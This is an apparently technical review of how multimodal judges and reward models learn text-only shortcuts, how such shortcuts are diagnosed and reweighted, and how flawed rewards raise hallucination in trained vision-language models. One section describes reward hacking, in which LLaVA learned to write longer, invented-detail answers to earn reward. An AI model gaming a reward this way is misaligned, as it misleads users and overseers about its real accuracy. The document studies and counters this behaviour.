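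An ablation with 10,000 training examples suggests that the visual errors were not the main reason agreement with people improved. The table gives Flex-Judge's results. Ranking distance measures how far a ranking is from the human one, so lower is better.

| Training data and reward | Accuracy on pairs without ties | Ranking distance |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62.3% | 0.517 |
| Ordinary preference pairs | 64.1% | 0.515 |
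| Pairs with planted errors | 64.4% | 0.513 |
| Three answers, ranking reward | 64.8% | 0.500 |

Ordinary preference pairs account for 1.8 points of the 2.5-point gain on pairs, and replacing them with planted errors added only 0.3. The ranking reward mattered more for rankings. Agreement with people is also an imprecise measure of grounding on this benchmark, because people usually prefer the more informative answer. The ablation would have been more useful on the test with altered visual facts.

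Training takes more effort at the start than the other methods, but the finished judge needs no second call or outside tools. Training doesn't always work. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 10,000 examples of labelled faults, and its average accuracy rose from 24.8% to 25.1%. Further training on preference pairs brought it back to 24.8%. They used a different task and different training methods from Park and colleagues, so we can't tell from the two results which of these made the difference.

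### Choosing a correction and retesting the judge

Outside tools suit a judge that can't make out the deciding detail in the image. If the judge answers correctly when asked the question directly but still grades wrongly, BIRCH, claim checking or training on visual errors is a better fit. Reweighting preference data is another option when a reward model's biases come from the wording of its training pairs.

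| Correction | Fault it mainly addresses | Measured result | Retested with the image removed or replaced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to inspect each input (Lee and colleagues) | Ignoring an input | Larger falls in score; accuracy not measured | Yes |
| Caption or own answer (Zou and colleagues) | Not using what the judge sees | Accuracy changed by −2.9 to +1.9 points | No |
| BIRCH (Zou and colleagues) | Favoring false detail | Accuracy rose by 2.6 to 9.8 points | No |
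| Claim checking (*MJ1*) | Not using what the judge sees | Accuracy rose by 1.7 and 3.8 points untrained, 18.5 trained | Untrained model only |
| Vision tools (Zhao and colleagues) | Failing to see | Accuracy rose by 2.4 to 6.4 points | No |
| Ranking visual errors (Park and colleagues) | Not using what the judge sees | Errors fell from 23.5% to 14.3% | No, but tested on altered visual facts |

A judge can describe an image without having used it, and the description can be wrong. A judge that misreads a blue mug as red may reject the correct answer for contradicting its description. It may also describe things that aren't in the image, as GPT-5.1 did when it cited a spiral in a black picture. *MJ1* found that its untrained model's verdicts were more consistent when it was given blank images than when it was given shuffled ones, and suggests that descriptions invented for a blank image can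 happen to agree with the answers. An auditor should therefore compare a sample of the descriptions with the images by hand. Having a different model write the description also helps, if the two models don't make the same mistakes.

The auditor can test whether a correction made the judge use the image more by running the plain and corrected judges on the same pairs, with and without the image. In the runs without the image, every call must omit it, including the call that writes the reference. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o scored 66.5% with the image and 65.5% without it, and BIRCH raised the first figure to 75.8%. If BIRCH also scored about 75% without the image, its gain would come from rereading the text more carefully. If it scored about 65%, the image's contribution would have risen from 1 point to roughly 11.

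## Finding and correcting text shortcuts in reward models

A developer can tell a prompted judge to describe the image before grading, but the usual kind of reward model only returns a number. If the wording of the answers in its training preference pairs predicts which answer is better, the model can learn to grade the wording. A wording pattern is a text-only shortcut if it predicts the label in one dataset but not in others.

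### How a reward model learns from pairs

The model scores both answers in a pair, and training lowers the Bradley-Terry loss:

*L* = −log σ(*r*(*Q*, *I*, *y*ᶜ) − *r*(*Q*, *I*, *y*ʳ)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here *r* is the model's score for an answer, given the question and the image. The function σ converts the preferred answer's lead into the probability that it is better, and the loss rises as that probability falls. When the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69, while a lead of 3 raises the probability to 0.95 and lowers the loss to 0.05. The loss depends only on the lead, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change it. A score of 8 therefore has no fixed meaning, and a developer shouldn't compare scores across questions.

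The loss is the same whether the preferred answer's lead in score comes from the image or from the wording. The size of the gradient pushing the two scores apart is one minus the predicted probability that the preferred answer wins, so it falls by about nine tenths, from 0.5 when the scores are equal to 0.05 when the lead is 3. If the wording alone produces a lead of 3, learning the visual evidence can reduce the loss on that pair only slightly.

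This matters only if the model learns the wording first. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Devil Is in the Details* that it does, because an image contains far more detail than a sentence and models learn the easiest useful features first. Their evidence is indirect. Letting the model split images into more pieces, which shows it finer detail, generally raised accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, but going from 6 pieces to 12 barely reduced the measured dependence on text. They also froze the part of the model that processes images, so training could not improve it.

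### Testing within and across datasets

Li, Wen and colleagues turned InternVL2-8B, an open VLM, into three reward models, each trained on one dataset:

- **VLFeedback** has 79,258 training instructions with four answers each, and GPT-4V supplied the preferences.
- **POVID** has 16,336 training instructions. Its creators made the rejected answers by inserting hallucinations into standard answers.
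- **RLHF-V** has 5,265 training instructions, and people corrected the errors in a model's answers.

They tested every model on new pairs from all three datasets, with no images shared between training and testing. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
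| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Accuracy averaged 91.4% when models were tested on the dataset they were trained on and 68.1% when they were tested on a different one. The model trained on POVID had perfect accuracy on POVID but did no better than guessing on RLHF-V.

Training set size explains little of this. With 3,000 VLFeedback instructions, the model averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, compared with 79.3% with all 79,258. Each instruction's four answers can form up to six pairs, so 3,000 instructions may still supply about as many pairs as POVID does. The datasets may also differ in which answers count as better. GPT-4V's preferences and human corrections are different standards, so a model that learned one perfectly could still lose accuracy on the other.

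Li, Wen and colleagues then removed the images from training, testing or both, and tested each model on its own dataset.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | – |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 1.2 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 1.4 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 2.8 |

The second row is about the datasets. In each one, a model that was never given an image predicted at least 85% of the labels. The last row is about the reward models, which were trained with images but lost only 2.8 points when the images were removed. This test is equivalent to removing the image from a prompted judge.

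Labels that can be predicted from text alone are not always flawed, since an answer that ignores the question is worse whatever the image shows. But a sound preference of that kind should carry over to other datasets, and the text-only models did poorly there. Because GPT-4V judged the answers in VLFeedback, any preference it has for detailed answers also becomes part of the labels, and a reward model can learn that preference from the text.

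### Inserted errors and answer length

The errors inserted in POVID often added descriptive details that the question had not asked for. A reward model could therefore learn the shortcut of penalizing unrequested description, whether or not it is true. If the question is what color the mug is, such a model might mark down "blue, with a white rim" even when the rim is white. Prompted judges tend to favor such description, so the direction of a reward model's bias depends on its training pairs.

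In a stress test, Li, Wen and colleagues slightly changed the wording of both answers to one POVID question. After this change, neither the reward model with images nor the text-only model scored the better answer higher. This is a single constructed example, but it fits the sharp drop on other datasets.

Length is the most familiar shortcut, but it can't explain these results by itself. The preferred answer is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID pairs, so always picking the shorter answer there would score at most 68.5%. Always picking the longer answer would score 59.8% on VLFeedback and 67.8% on RLHF-V. The text-only models scored 99.5% on POVID, 85.4% on VLFeedback and 85.5% on RLHF-V. When Li, Wen and colleagues balanced the test sets for length, the text-only models lost only a little accuracy.

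*BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divided each score by the logarithm of the answer's length to correct for length bias, but this did not improve the reward model. The correction assumes that length bias always favors long answers, which would be wrong for POVID.

### Shortcut-failure degradation

A text-only twin is a reward model with the same starting weights and training pairs as the ordinary reward model, but without the images. Li, Wen and colleagues use it as a proxy for whatever shortcuts the text contains. They have the twin grade the pairs in an unfamiliar dataset, then split the pairs into those it gets right and those it gets wrong. Shortcut-failure degradation is the ordinary reward model's accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second.

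Across the six combinations of training and test dataset, the difference ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5. Even though the ordinary models had the images, they did much worse on examples where the text misled their text-only twins.

Some of this gap would appear even without a shared shortcut, because some pairs are hard for any model and some have wrong labels. Suppose two models are each right on 86% of the easy half of a dataset and guess on the other half, so both are 68% accurate overall. If their errors are otherwise unrelated, the first model will be right on 73% of the pairs the second got right and 58% of the pairs it got wrong, a 15-point gap from difficulty alone. The reported average gap of 39.5 points is well above this, but not all of it can be attributed to dependence on text.

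To estimate how much of the gap comes from shortcuts, an auditor can use a text-only model trained on another dataset as a control. This model will also fail on hard and mislabelled pairs, but it shouldn't have learned the first dataset's shortcuts. If sorting the pairs with the control gives a gap of 15 points and sorting them with the twin gives 40, the extra 25 points are better evidence of a shortcut than the full 40.

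### Giving more weight to pairs that the text gets wrong

Li, Wen and colleagues also use the twin to correct the reward model. They train both together, and weight each pair by the twin's share of the combined loss:

*w* = *L*ₜ / (*L* + *L*ₜ).

*L* is the loss of the model with images and *L*ₜ is the loss of the twin. The reward model then trains on *w* × *L*. The training program treats *w* as a fixed number at each step, so the model can't lower its loss by changing the weight. Two pairs show the effect:

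| Pair | *L* | *L*ₜ | Weight | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text misleads the twin | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.8/2.0 = 0.9 | 0.18 |
| The text gives the label away | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 | 0.09 |

The second pair adds 3.5 times as much to the total loss as the first before weighting, but only about half as much after. The weighted loss is always smaller than the twin's own loss, so a pair that is easy to solve from the text can never add much to the total.

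In theory, the weight reflects how much the image adds to the text. If both models reach the lowest loss possible with their inputs, and the image removes a share ρ of the uncertainty that the text leaves, the average weight is about 1/(2 − ρ). It is 0.5 when the image adds nothing and 1 when the image removes all the remaining uncertainty.

This method needs no list of shortcuts, so a twin can pick up patterns that nobody has thought to look for. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting and confidence markers as typical shortcuts in reward models generally, and notes that many corrections depend on features chosen in advance.

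The weighting can also give too much weight to mislabeled pairs. If both models score the wrongly rejected answer higher on such a pair, their losses might both be 2, which gives a weight of 0.5, four times that of the second pair in the table. A developer should therefore check for wrong labels before using this method, especially among pairs where the twin's loss is high.

The correction raised average accuracy across datasets from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered it within datasets from 91.4% to 90.2%. Shortcut-failure degradation fell in all six combinations. The 2- and 4-billion-parameter versions of InternVL2 also gained 6.4 and 6.8 points across datasets. The method requires training a second model, but the developer can discard it afterwards, so grading takes no more compute than before.

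### Choosing the best of 64 answers

To be useful, a reward model must pick good answers from those written by the model it is meant to improve. Li, Wen and colleagues had InternVL2-8B write 64 answers to each question in three benchmarks, kept the answer with the highest reward for each question, and had GPT-4o grade it. MMHal-V is MMHal-Bench with the images included in the grading. Higher scores are better in every column.

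| Training data and method | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

In three cases, answers chosen by the standard reward model scored lower than answers produced without selection. The POVID model lost 3.7 points on LLaVA-Bench and the RLHF-V model lost 3.5 on MM-Vet. The third loss, 0.2 points on LLaVA-Bench, is too small to mean much. The POVID and RLHF-V models were at least 87% accurate on test pairs from their own datasets, so high accuracy there didn't guarantee useful selection.

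The reweighted models beat both the standard models and no selection in all nine comparisons, though in one case the gain over no selection was only half a point. GPT-4o is an imperfect judge of these gains because it strongly favored informative answers when Zou and colleagues tested it.

### Constructing pairs with fewer clues

Later work has done more to support the diagnosis than to test the reweighting. *DT2IT-MRM* found a similar pattern with a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B. After training on 50,000 pairs from MM-RLHF, the model scored 94.7% on the small benchmark from the same project but only 51.2% on VL-RewardBench. *DT2IT-MRM* warns that a fixed set of models wrote MM-RLHF's answers and the stronger ones usually won, so a reward model can learn to recognize the stronger models' style.

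Its remedy is to draw both answers from the same model. Trained on 50,000 pairs made this way, the reward model scored 77.1% and 75.9% on the same two benchmarks. Using the same model for both answers may not fully explain these scores, because the procedure also gave GPT-5.2 a reference answer when it labelled the pairs. When every answer to a question is poor, however, a different model writes a better one using the reference, so the two answers no longer come from the same model. When every answer is good, the original model produces a worse one from a noisier version of the image, so both answers still come from the same model.

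Li, Fan and colleagues, who trained small reward models on top of frozen VLMs, give a mathematical reason to care about authorship. Under idealized conditions, the score that minimizes their version of the Bradley-Terry loss is, up to scale and a constant,

log(*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*)),

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities of answer *y* among the preferred and the rejected answers to that question and image. Anything that is more common on one side affects the score, whether it is truth, length or an author's favorite phrase.

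They showed this by training a reward model to prefer human captions to a VLM's captions of the same images. It scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance. In all four tests where it chose among a VLM's captions, it picked ones with more hallucinated objects than random choice did. It had apparently learned to tell human captions from model captions, which doesn't help when models wrote every option.

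The two papers disagree about planting errors. *DT2IT-MRM* rejects the practice because reward models learn the patterns that editing leaves behind, and cites the work on POVID. Li, Fan and colleagues got good results from one-word edits, such as calling a red fence blue. With the VLM frozen and 15,000 pairs of each kind, these edits gave 70.9% on VL-RewardBench, against 66.0% for pairs from RLAIF-V, a dataset of AI-labelled preferences. When they also trained the language part of the VLM, the advantage disappeared and the RLAIF-V pairs gave 73.5%.

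The size and style of the edit probably explain much of the disagreement. Inserting a description changes an answer's content and often its length, while swapping "red" for "blue" leaves far fewer signs of editing. Li, Fan and colleagues also checked whether their reward models relied on such signs, using edits that kept the caption true. The 2-billion-parameter model preferred the unedited caption 51.2% of the time, so it hadn't simply learned to reject edited text. The 8-billion-parameter model preferred it only 29.1% of the time, so it had some other bias related to the editing.

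Other construction methods leave predictable clues. The survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025) reports that the rejected answers in MMPR were made by cutting off a good answer and having the model continue it without the image. The second half of the rejected answer may therefore be vaguer or more generic. Image DPO instead blurs or pixelates the image and leaves the text unchanged. A text-only twin can do no better than chance on such pairs, but a reward model could learn to prefer sharp images without checking the answer.

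### Adding text-only preference data

Several teams have improved multimodal reward models with text-only preference pairs, which are plentiful. *RoVRM* (2024), an early example, used more than 340,000 of them, along with about 83,000 ordinary pairs with images and a set of pairs whose images it had replaced with captions.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of 11 datasets, starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On Multimodal RewardBench, the models trained on five of the six text-only datasets reached 68–71% accuracy, about the same as the model trained on the best image dataset, MMPR (70%). On the hallucination questions in VL-RewardBench, the models trained on the four text-only datasets with reported results reached 58–63%, while those trained on the three strongest image datasets reached 78–96%.

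Some of these figures may be unreliable. In the detailed results for the text-only datasets, the VL-RewardBench reasoning score is identical to the average in every row, which looks like a copying error. RLAIF-V's 92.4% on hallucination may also be inflated, since Li, Fan and colleagues found that 326 of VL-RewardBench's 1,247 pairs overlap with its training data. *DT2IT-MRM* also disputes the final BaseReward model's scores. Weighted by category size, the model's VL-RewardBench results should average 86.1%, but the paper reports 82.2%.

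*MSRL* trained a generative reward model by reinforcement learning in three stages: 400,000 text-only pairs, then 20,000 with captions in place of images, then 20,000 with the images. The model averaged 75.9% accuracy on VL-RewardBench, compared with 66.6% for a model trained only on the image pairs. Most of the gain came from general questions, where accuracy rose by 18.2 points, compared with 6.0 on reasoning and only 3.7 on hallucination. Without the text-only stage, average accuracy fell to 68.8%.

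These findings are compatible with those of Li, Wen and colleagues. A text-only pair can teach a model to recognize faulty arithmetic or an unsafe reply, which also helps when there is an image, but it can't teach the model to check a mug's color. Part of the benefit may also come from benchmark pairs that can be judged from the text alone, so a developer who adds text-only data should compare accuracy with and without images, both before and after adding it.

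Preference training can also weaken a model's vision. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) reports this for reward models that grade generated images, even those built on strong VLMs. Its remedy is to add visual reasoning examples to the preference training.

### Auditing a new preference dataset

An auditor can look for text shortcuts before anyone trains on a dataset's rewards:

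1. **Find out who wrote each side.** Record which model or person produced the preferred and rejected answers, who labelled them, and whether anyone edited them. A difference in author or procedure is the first suspect.
2. **Split the data by image.** Keep at least 1,000 pairs for testing, and make sure that none of their images appears in training. Look for near-duplicate images and identical questions in the benchmarks as well.
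3. **Try simple rules.** Measure how often the preferred answer is the longer one, and how often it contains lists, hedges or unrequested details.
4. **Train a text-only twin and an ordinary reward model.** Use the same pairs, starting weights and settings. Test both on the held-out pairs, and again on a subset balanced for length.
5. **Remove the images from the ordinary model at test time.** This shows whether the model needs them.
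6. **Test both models on another dataset.** Choose one with different authors and a different labelling method, and calculate shortcut-failure degradation with the control described above.
7. **Read the extremes.** Pairs that the twin gets right with great confidence may reveal the shortcut. Pairs that it gets wrong with great confidence either need the image or have the wrong label.

The twin's results suggest what to do next:

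| Twin on held-out pairs | Twin on other datasets | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 50% | Near 50% | The text gives little away | Check that the ordinary model does better |
| High | High | The text shows a difference in quality that many datasets share, or a bias they share | Add pairs that only the image can settle |
| High | Near or below 50% | The dataset has its own shortcut | Rebuild the pairs or reweight them |

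With 1,000 test pairs, chance alone can move the twin's accuracy about 3 points above or below 50%, so 60% is cause for concern but 52% is not.

Rebuilding the dataset is better when the shortcut has an obvious cause, such as the rejected answers having a different author. Reweighting is better when the dataset is too expensive to replace or nobody can identify the shortcut. Reweighting can't help much if the preferred answer can be picked from the text alone in nearly every pair, as in POVID, because few pairs remain from which the model could learn to use the image.

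As a last check, the auditor should have the reward model choose among several answers from the model it will be used to train, and have people grade the choices against the images. Li, Fan and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy did not predict how well their reward models chose among answers. After they retrained one reward model on a VLM's own correct and incorrect answers, it chose captions with fewer hallucinated objects, although its accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%.

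## How rewards that ignore the image affect hallucination

Unlike choosing the best of 64 answers, training on a judge's grades changes the model that writes the answers. If the judge rewards false detail, the model can keep adding it after the judge is no longer used.

### How a text-only reward multiplies the odds

Developers who use reinforcement learning usually want a high average reward from a model that stays close to the one they started with. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write this as maximizing

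E[*r*(*Q*, *I*, *y*)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀ is the starting model, π is the trained model, and KL measures how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the starting model's. The weight β sets how much that movement costs. Their formula is for text models, but the image *I* can be treated as one more input. The model that maximizes this objective gives answer *y* the probability

π(*y* | *Q*, *I*) = π₀(*y* | *Q*, *I*) × exp(*r*(*Q*, *I*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*Q*, *I*),

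where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing one answer's probability by another's removes *Z*:

odds after training = odds before training × exp(reward advantage/β).

Suppose a photograph shows a blue mug with a white rim. Before training, a model answers "blue" 80% of the time and "blue, with a black rim" 20% of the time, so the odds of the false answer are 1 to 4. The judge grades from the text alone and gives the more detailed answer one more point. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds by e² ≈ 7.4, which makes them about 1.85 to 1. The model then gives the false answer 65% of the time.

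The multiplier is the same for every photograph because the reward advantage doesn't depend on the photograph. If another mug does have a black rim and the model already said so 80% of the time, training raises that to 97%, which is an improvement. But the difference between the two photographs in how often the model mentions a black rim falls from 60 percentage points to 32, so the model's answers depend less on the image even though its vision is no worse.

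A stronger penalty reduces the damage. The false answer's share rises only to 40% with β at 1, but exceeds 99.9% with β at 0.1. However, a stronger penalty also weakens the reward's effect in cases where the reward is correct.

A judge that uses the image can still increase hallucination. If it adds 1 point for detail and subtracts half a point when the detail is false, the false answer still scores half a point higher. With β at 0.5, its share doubles from 20% to 40%. The share falls only if the deduction for falsehood is larger than the bonus for detail.

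All these figures describe the end point of ideal training, and a real run usually stops short of it. Because the model uses the same weights for every question, a tendency to add detail may also spread to questions where the judge never rewarded it.

### An early case of reward hacking

Sun and colleagues ran into this problem in 2023, when they trained LLaVA by reinforcement learning on human preferences. Crowdworkers compared answers to 10,000 prompts and had to put honesty first, considering helpfulness only when neither answer contained a hallucination. The labels therefore favored grounded answers, but the reward model trained on them sometimes failed to detect hallucinations, which Sun and colleagues blame on the weak visual understanding of the VLM they built it from. LLaVA learned to write longer answers instead of more accurate ones. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns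 more reward without getting better by human standards.

They made three changes to the reward:

- **Written facts.** The reward model received five captions of the photograph, or three written explanations of the correct answer, along with the image. It had this text both while it was being trained and while it was grading.
- **Correct options.** For yes/no and multiple-choice questions, a program added 2 points if the answer matched the known correct option.
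- **Length.** A program subtracted points in proportion to length. An answer of 100 tokens lost about 1.1 points on a general question and 4.5 on a request for a detailed description.

On questions that required complex reasoning, the published length setting has the opposite sign, so longer answers apparently received slightly higher rewards. This may have contributed to the trained model's score of about 110% on those questions.

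The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model. Text-only GPT-4 graded both benchmarks.

| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary reward model | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| All three changes | 94.1 | 2.1 |

The ordinary reward raised the general quality score by 7 points without improving the score on questions designed to provoke hallucinations. The three changes together raised both scores, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

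The share of answers containing a hallucination rose from 67% to 68% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 55% to 57% for the 13-billion-parameter one, a difference of one or two answers out of 96. The MMHal-Bench score also counts informativeness, so it can rise while hallucinations stay just as common. Sun and colleagues write that their method "effectively minimizes hallucinated outputs", but these rates don't support that claim. They give no rate for the ordinary reward, so the changes may still have prevented a larger increase.

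One of their examples of a more helpful answer shows the difficulty. The question was where a photograph was taken, and the human answer inferred an airport in Houston from the slogan "Welcome to Houston, Texas". Before reinforcement learning, the model answered "the Houston airport". Afterwards, it named George Bush Intercontinental Airport and said a large sign gave the airport's name. Houston has more than one airport, so if the sign shows only the slogan, the model guessed the name and invented the evidence for it, much as in the park bench case.

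### Preference training without the images

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the best model so that it gives the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

*r* = β log(π(*y* | *Q*, *I*)/π₀(*y* | *Q*, *I*)) + β log *Z*(*Q*, *I*).

They then put this into the Bradley-Terry loss, the one used to train reward models. Both answers in a pair have the same question and image, so *Z* cancels, and the loss is

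*L* = −log σ(β log[π(*y*ᶜ)/π₀(*y*ᶜ)] − β log[π(*y*ʳ)/π₀(*y*ʳ)]).

Training makes the preferred answer *y*ᶜ more likely relative to the rejected answer *y*ʳ. A judge has often labelled the pairs beforehand, though none grades answers during training. If the wording of the answers predicts those labels, the model can learn the wording directly from the pairs.

*mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trained Bunny, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without them. The version trained without images scored about the same on MMHal-Bench, or slightly better. This is not very surprising, because the pairs came from VLFeedback, whose labels a text-only reward model could predict with 85% accuracy. The comparison is also limited because training with images raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6, so there was little benefit to lose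 by removing them.

Their remedy adds pairs that differ only in the image. The question and the answer stay the same, and the model has to make the answer more likely with the original image *I* than with a randomly cropped version *I*′:

*L* = −log σ(β log[π(*y* | *I*)/π₀(*y* | *I*)] − β log[π(*y* | *I*′)/π₀(*y* | *I*′)]).

A model that ignores the image gives the answer the same probability both times, so its loss stays at 0.69 whatever it learns about wording. Wang and colleagues' complete method, mDPO, also includes a term that keeps the preferred answer from becoming less likely, since DPO can widen the gap between two answers' probabilities while lowering both.

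| Model and training | MMHal-Bench score | Answers with a hallucination | Objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B, untrained | 2.11 | 58% | 75.6% |
| Bunny 3B, DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 74.1% |
| Bunny 3B, mDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, untrained | 2.19 | 57% | 51.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 2.14 | 65% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO | 2.39 | 54% | 52.4% |

The last column comes from AMBER, another benchmark, and gives the share of the objects in an image that the model's description mentions.

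Ordinary DPO made LLaVA hallucinate on about eight more of the 96 questions, but on a separate test, the share of its image descriptions that mentioned a nonexistent object fell from 54.7% to 49.0%. Bunny hallucinated much less with mDPO, and about half of the gain over DPO came from the 12 questions about things that are not in the picture. Bunny also mentioned fewer of the objects that were there, so part of the improvement may come from less detailed responses.

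### What later work found about image pairs

Two later papers argue that mDPO's loss omits a term. *Z* depends on the image, so it no longer cancels when the two sides of a pair have different images, and the loss should include β log[*Z*(*Q*, *I*)/*Z*(*Q*, *I*′)]. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) made this point first. In *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect of omitting it. With one set of images, training on image pairs alone scored 1.97 points lower than training on answer pairs, and with another set it scored 0.56 points lower. The missing term may not explain all of that difference, because models also learn different things from the two kinds of pair.

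Deng, Zou and colleagues also argue that the rejected images are often too easy to recognize. If a program generates a whole new picture, the model can learn to reject the picture's style without checking the detail that matters. They instead edited one detail in each original image and rewrote the answer to match. To make *Z* cancel, they put both images in the same prompt and told the model which one to answer about.

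They compared the methods on two newer VLMs, averaging the scores from five benchmarks. The mDPO method beat ordinary DPO by 0.2 to 1.6 points, and their own method beat it by 0.7 to 3.0. For one of the VLMs, the edited examples raised ordinary DPO's score by 1.1 points and cut mDPO's lead from 0.7 to 0.2. For the other, they barely changed DPO's score, and mDPO's lead grew slightly. Image pairs therefore seem to help, but much less than the Bunny results suggest.

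In *PEA-DPO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a LLaVA model was still poor at distinguishing images from versions with key content removed after DPO. They compared the model's internal representations of 200 images, which is suggestive but doesn't show what the model would have answered. To make harder image pairs, they created 30 versions of each image, each with a random 9% masked, and kept the one that an image-comparison model rated least like the original.

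Feng and colleagues' full method reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 54% to 36%. Most of the benefit came from the answer pairs. The rate was 45% without them and 38% without the image pairs, and the latter differs from the full method's result by only two answers. In the mDPO experiment, however, removing the image pairs raised Bunny's rate from 42% to 53%. One possible reason for the difference is that Feng and colleagues took their answer pairs from a dataset labeled by checking each claim against the image, so the model could already learn from those pairs to base its answers on the image. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

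The trained model also mentioned fewer of the objects present, 46.7% compared with 51.0% before training. To show that it wasn't simply saying less, Feng and colleagues measured how many of the objects in each image it mentioned on another benchmark. It did about as well as one rival method and much better than another, but they don't report the untrained model's score, which is needed to tell whether training made the model say less.

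### Rewards that check the final answer

Developers often compare the model's final answer with a known correct one instead of using a judge. This reward can't favor false detail the way a biased judge does, but a model may still earn it from the text alone.

In *Same Reward, Different Skills* (October 2026), much of what two VLMs learned from reinforcement learning on geometry problems did not come from the diagrams. After 100 training steps with the real diagrams, the smaller model's accuracy rose by 23.8 percentage points. When gray canvases replaced the diagrams in training, its accuracy on real diagrams still rose by 12.5 points. For the larger, 7-billion-parameter model, training on gray canvases recovered 78% of the gain from training on real diagrams.

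The researchers then built a task that required the image. The model saw a plot of labelled points and answered a question such as "What is the *x*-coordinate of the lowest point?" The question didn't name the point, so the model had to find it before reading the value. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for the right format. One comparison was between runs with only the plots and runs where each prompt also included a caption from which the model could read the answer.

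Both groups learned to earn almost the whole reward. On new and more crowded plots without captions, accuracy rose by 0.323 for the models trained without captions and by only 0.120 for those trained with them. All the models had the images throughout training, so including the images was not enough to make the models learn from them. A developer who puts captions or reference facts in the training prompt may let the model earn the reward without using the image. Giving such text only to the judge, as Sun and colleagues did, doesn't have this effect.

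Long training can also damage skills the model already had. In two runs of 400 steps on geometry problems with real diagrams, accuracy on the benchmark rose from 17.5% to about 44%. But accuracy on finding a named point in a plot fell from 45.5% to about 41%, after a small early rise.

Adding tasks that require the image may be a fairly easy remedy. The model gained 0.275 on the crowded plots when a third of its training prompts came from the plot task and the rest from ordinary data, compared with 0.330 when every prompt came from the plot task. The mixed training also preserved accuracy on ordinary questions, which training on plots alone reduced. Nobody has shown that this works as well for photographs, where it is harder to guarantee that a question needs the image.

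### Medical questions

Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, looked for the same problem in medical models. They tested a VLM before and after reinforcement learning on medical images, using 400 questions from four benchmarks. They asked each question with the right image, a gray image, and an image from another question in the same benchmark. Image sensitivity is the share of answers that changed when they swapped the image.

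Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 58.8%, while image sensitivity fell from 48.2% to 39.8%. The gain in accuracy could be chance, because its standard error would be 2.2 points if training changed whether the model was correct on 20% of the questions. The fall in sensitivity is harder to attribute to chance.

The results also differ between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, right image | Accuracy, gray image | Image sensitivity |
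|---|---|---|---|
| PathVQA | 62% → 60% | 48% → 48% | 42% → 32% |
| PMC-VQA | 50% → 57% | 29% → 48% | 63% → 55% |
| SLAKE | 60% → 55% | 53% → 45% | 45% → 43% |
| VQA-RAD | 54% → 63% | 44% → 44% | 43% → 29% |

The text shortcut is clearest on PMC-VQA, which supplied the training questions. Accuracy there rose by 7 points with the right image and by 19 with a gray one, so the model had apparently learned patterns in the questions and answer options. On VQA-RAD, accuracy rose with the right image and stayed the same without it. The right image therefore became more useful to the model, even though image sensitivity fell more on VQA-RAD than on any other dataset.

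Zafar and colleagues go too far in concluding that the model ignored the image entirely for the 60% of answers that stayed the same. Two scans can have the same correct answer if the question is whether the liver is normal. Sensitivity also falls when a model simply becomes more confident, as in the mug example, where the same multiplier narrowed the gap between the two photographs.

Readers could not tell from a model's explanation whether the model had used the image. Between 68% and 74% of responses described something visual that the question hadn't mentioned, even though many of the answers stayed the same with a different image. In an example from Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, a model trained only on medical text received a chest X-ray with a question about the liver. It noted that a chest X-ray is unsuitable for assessing the liver, then described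 the liver as normal.

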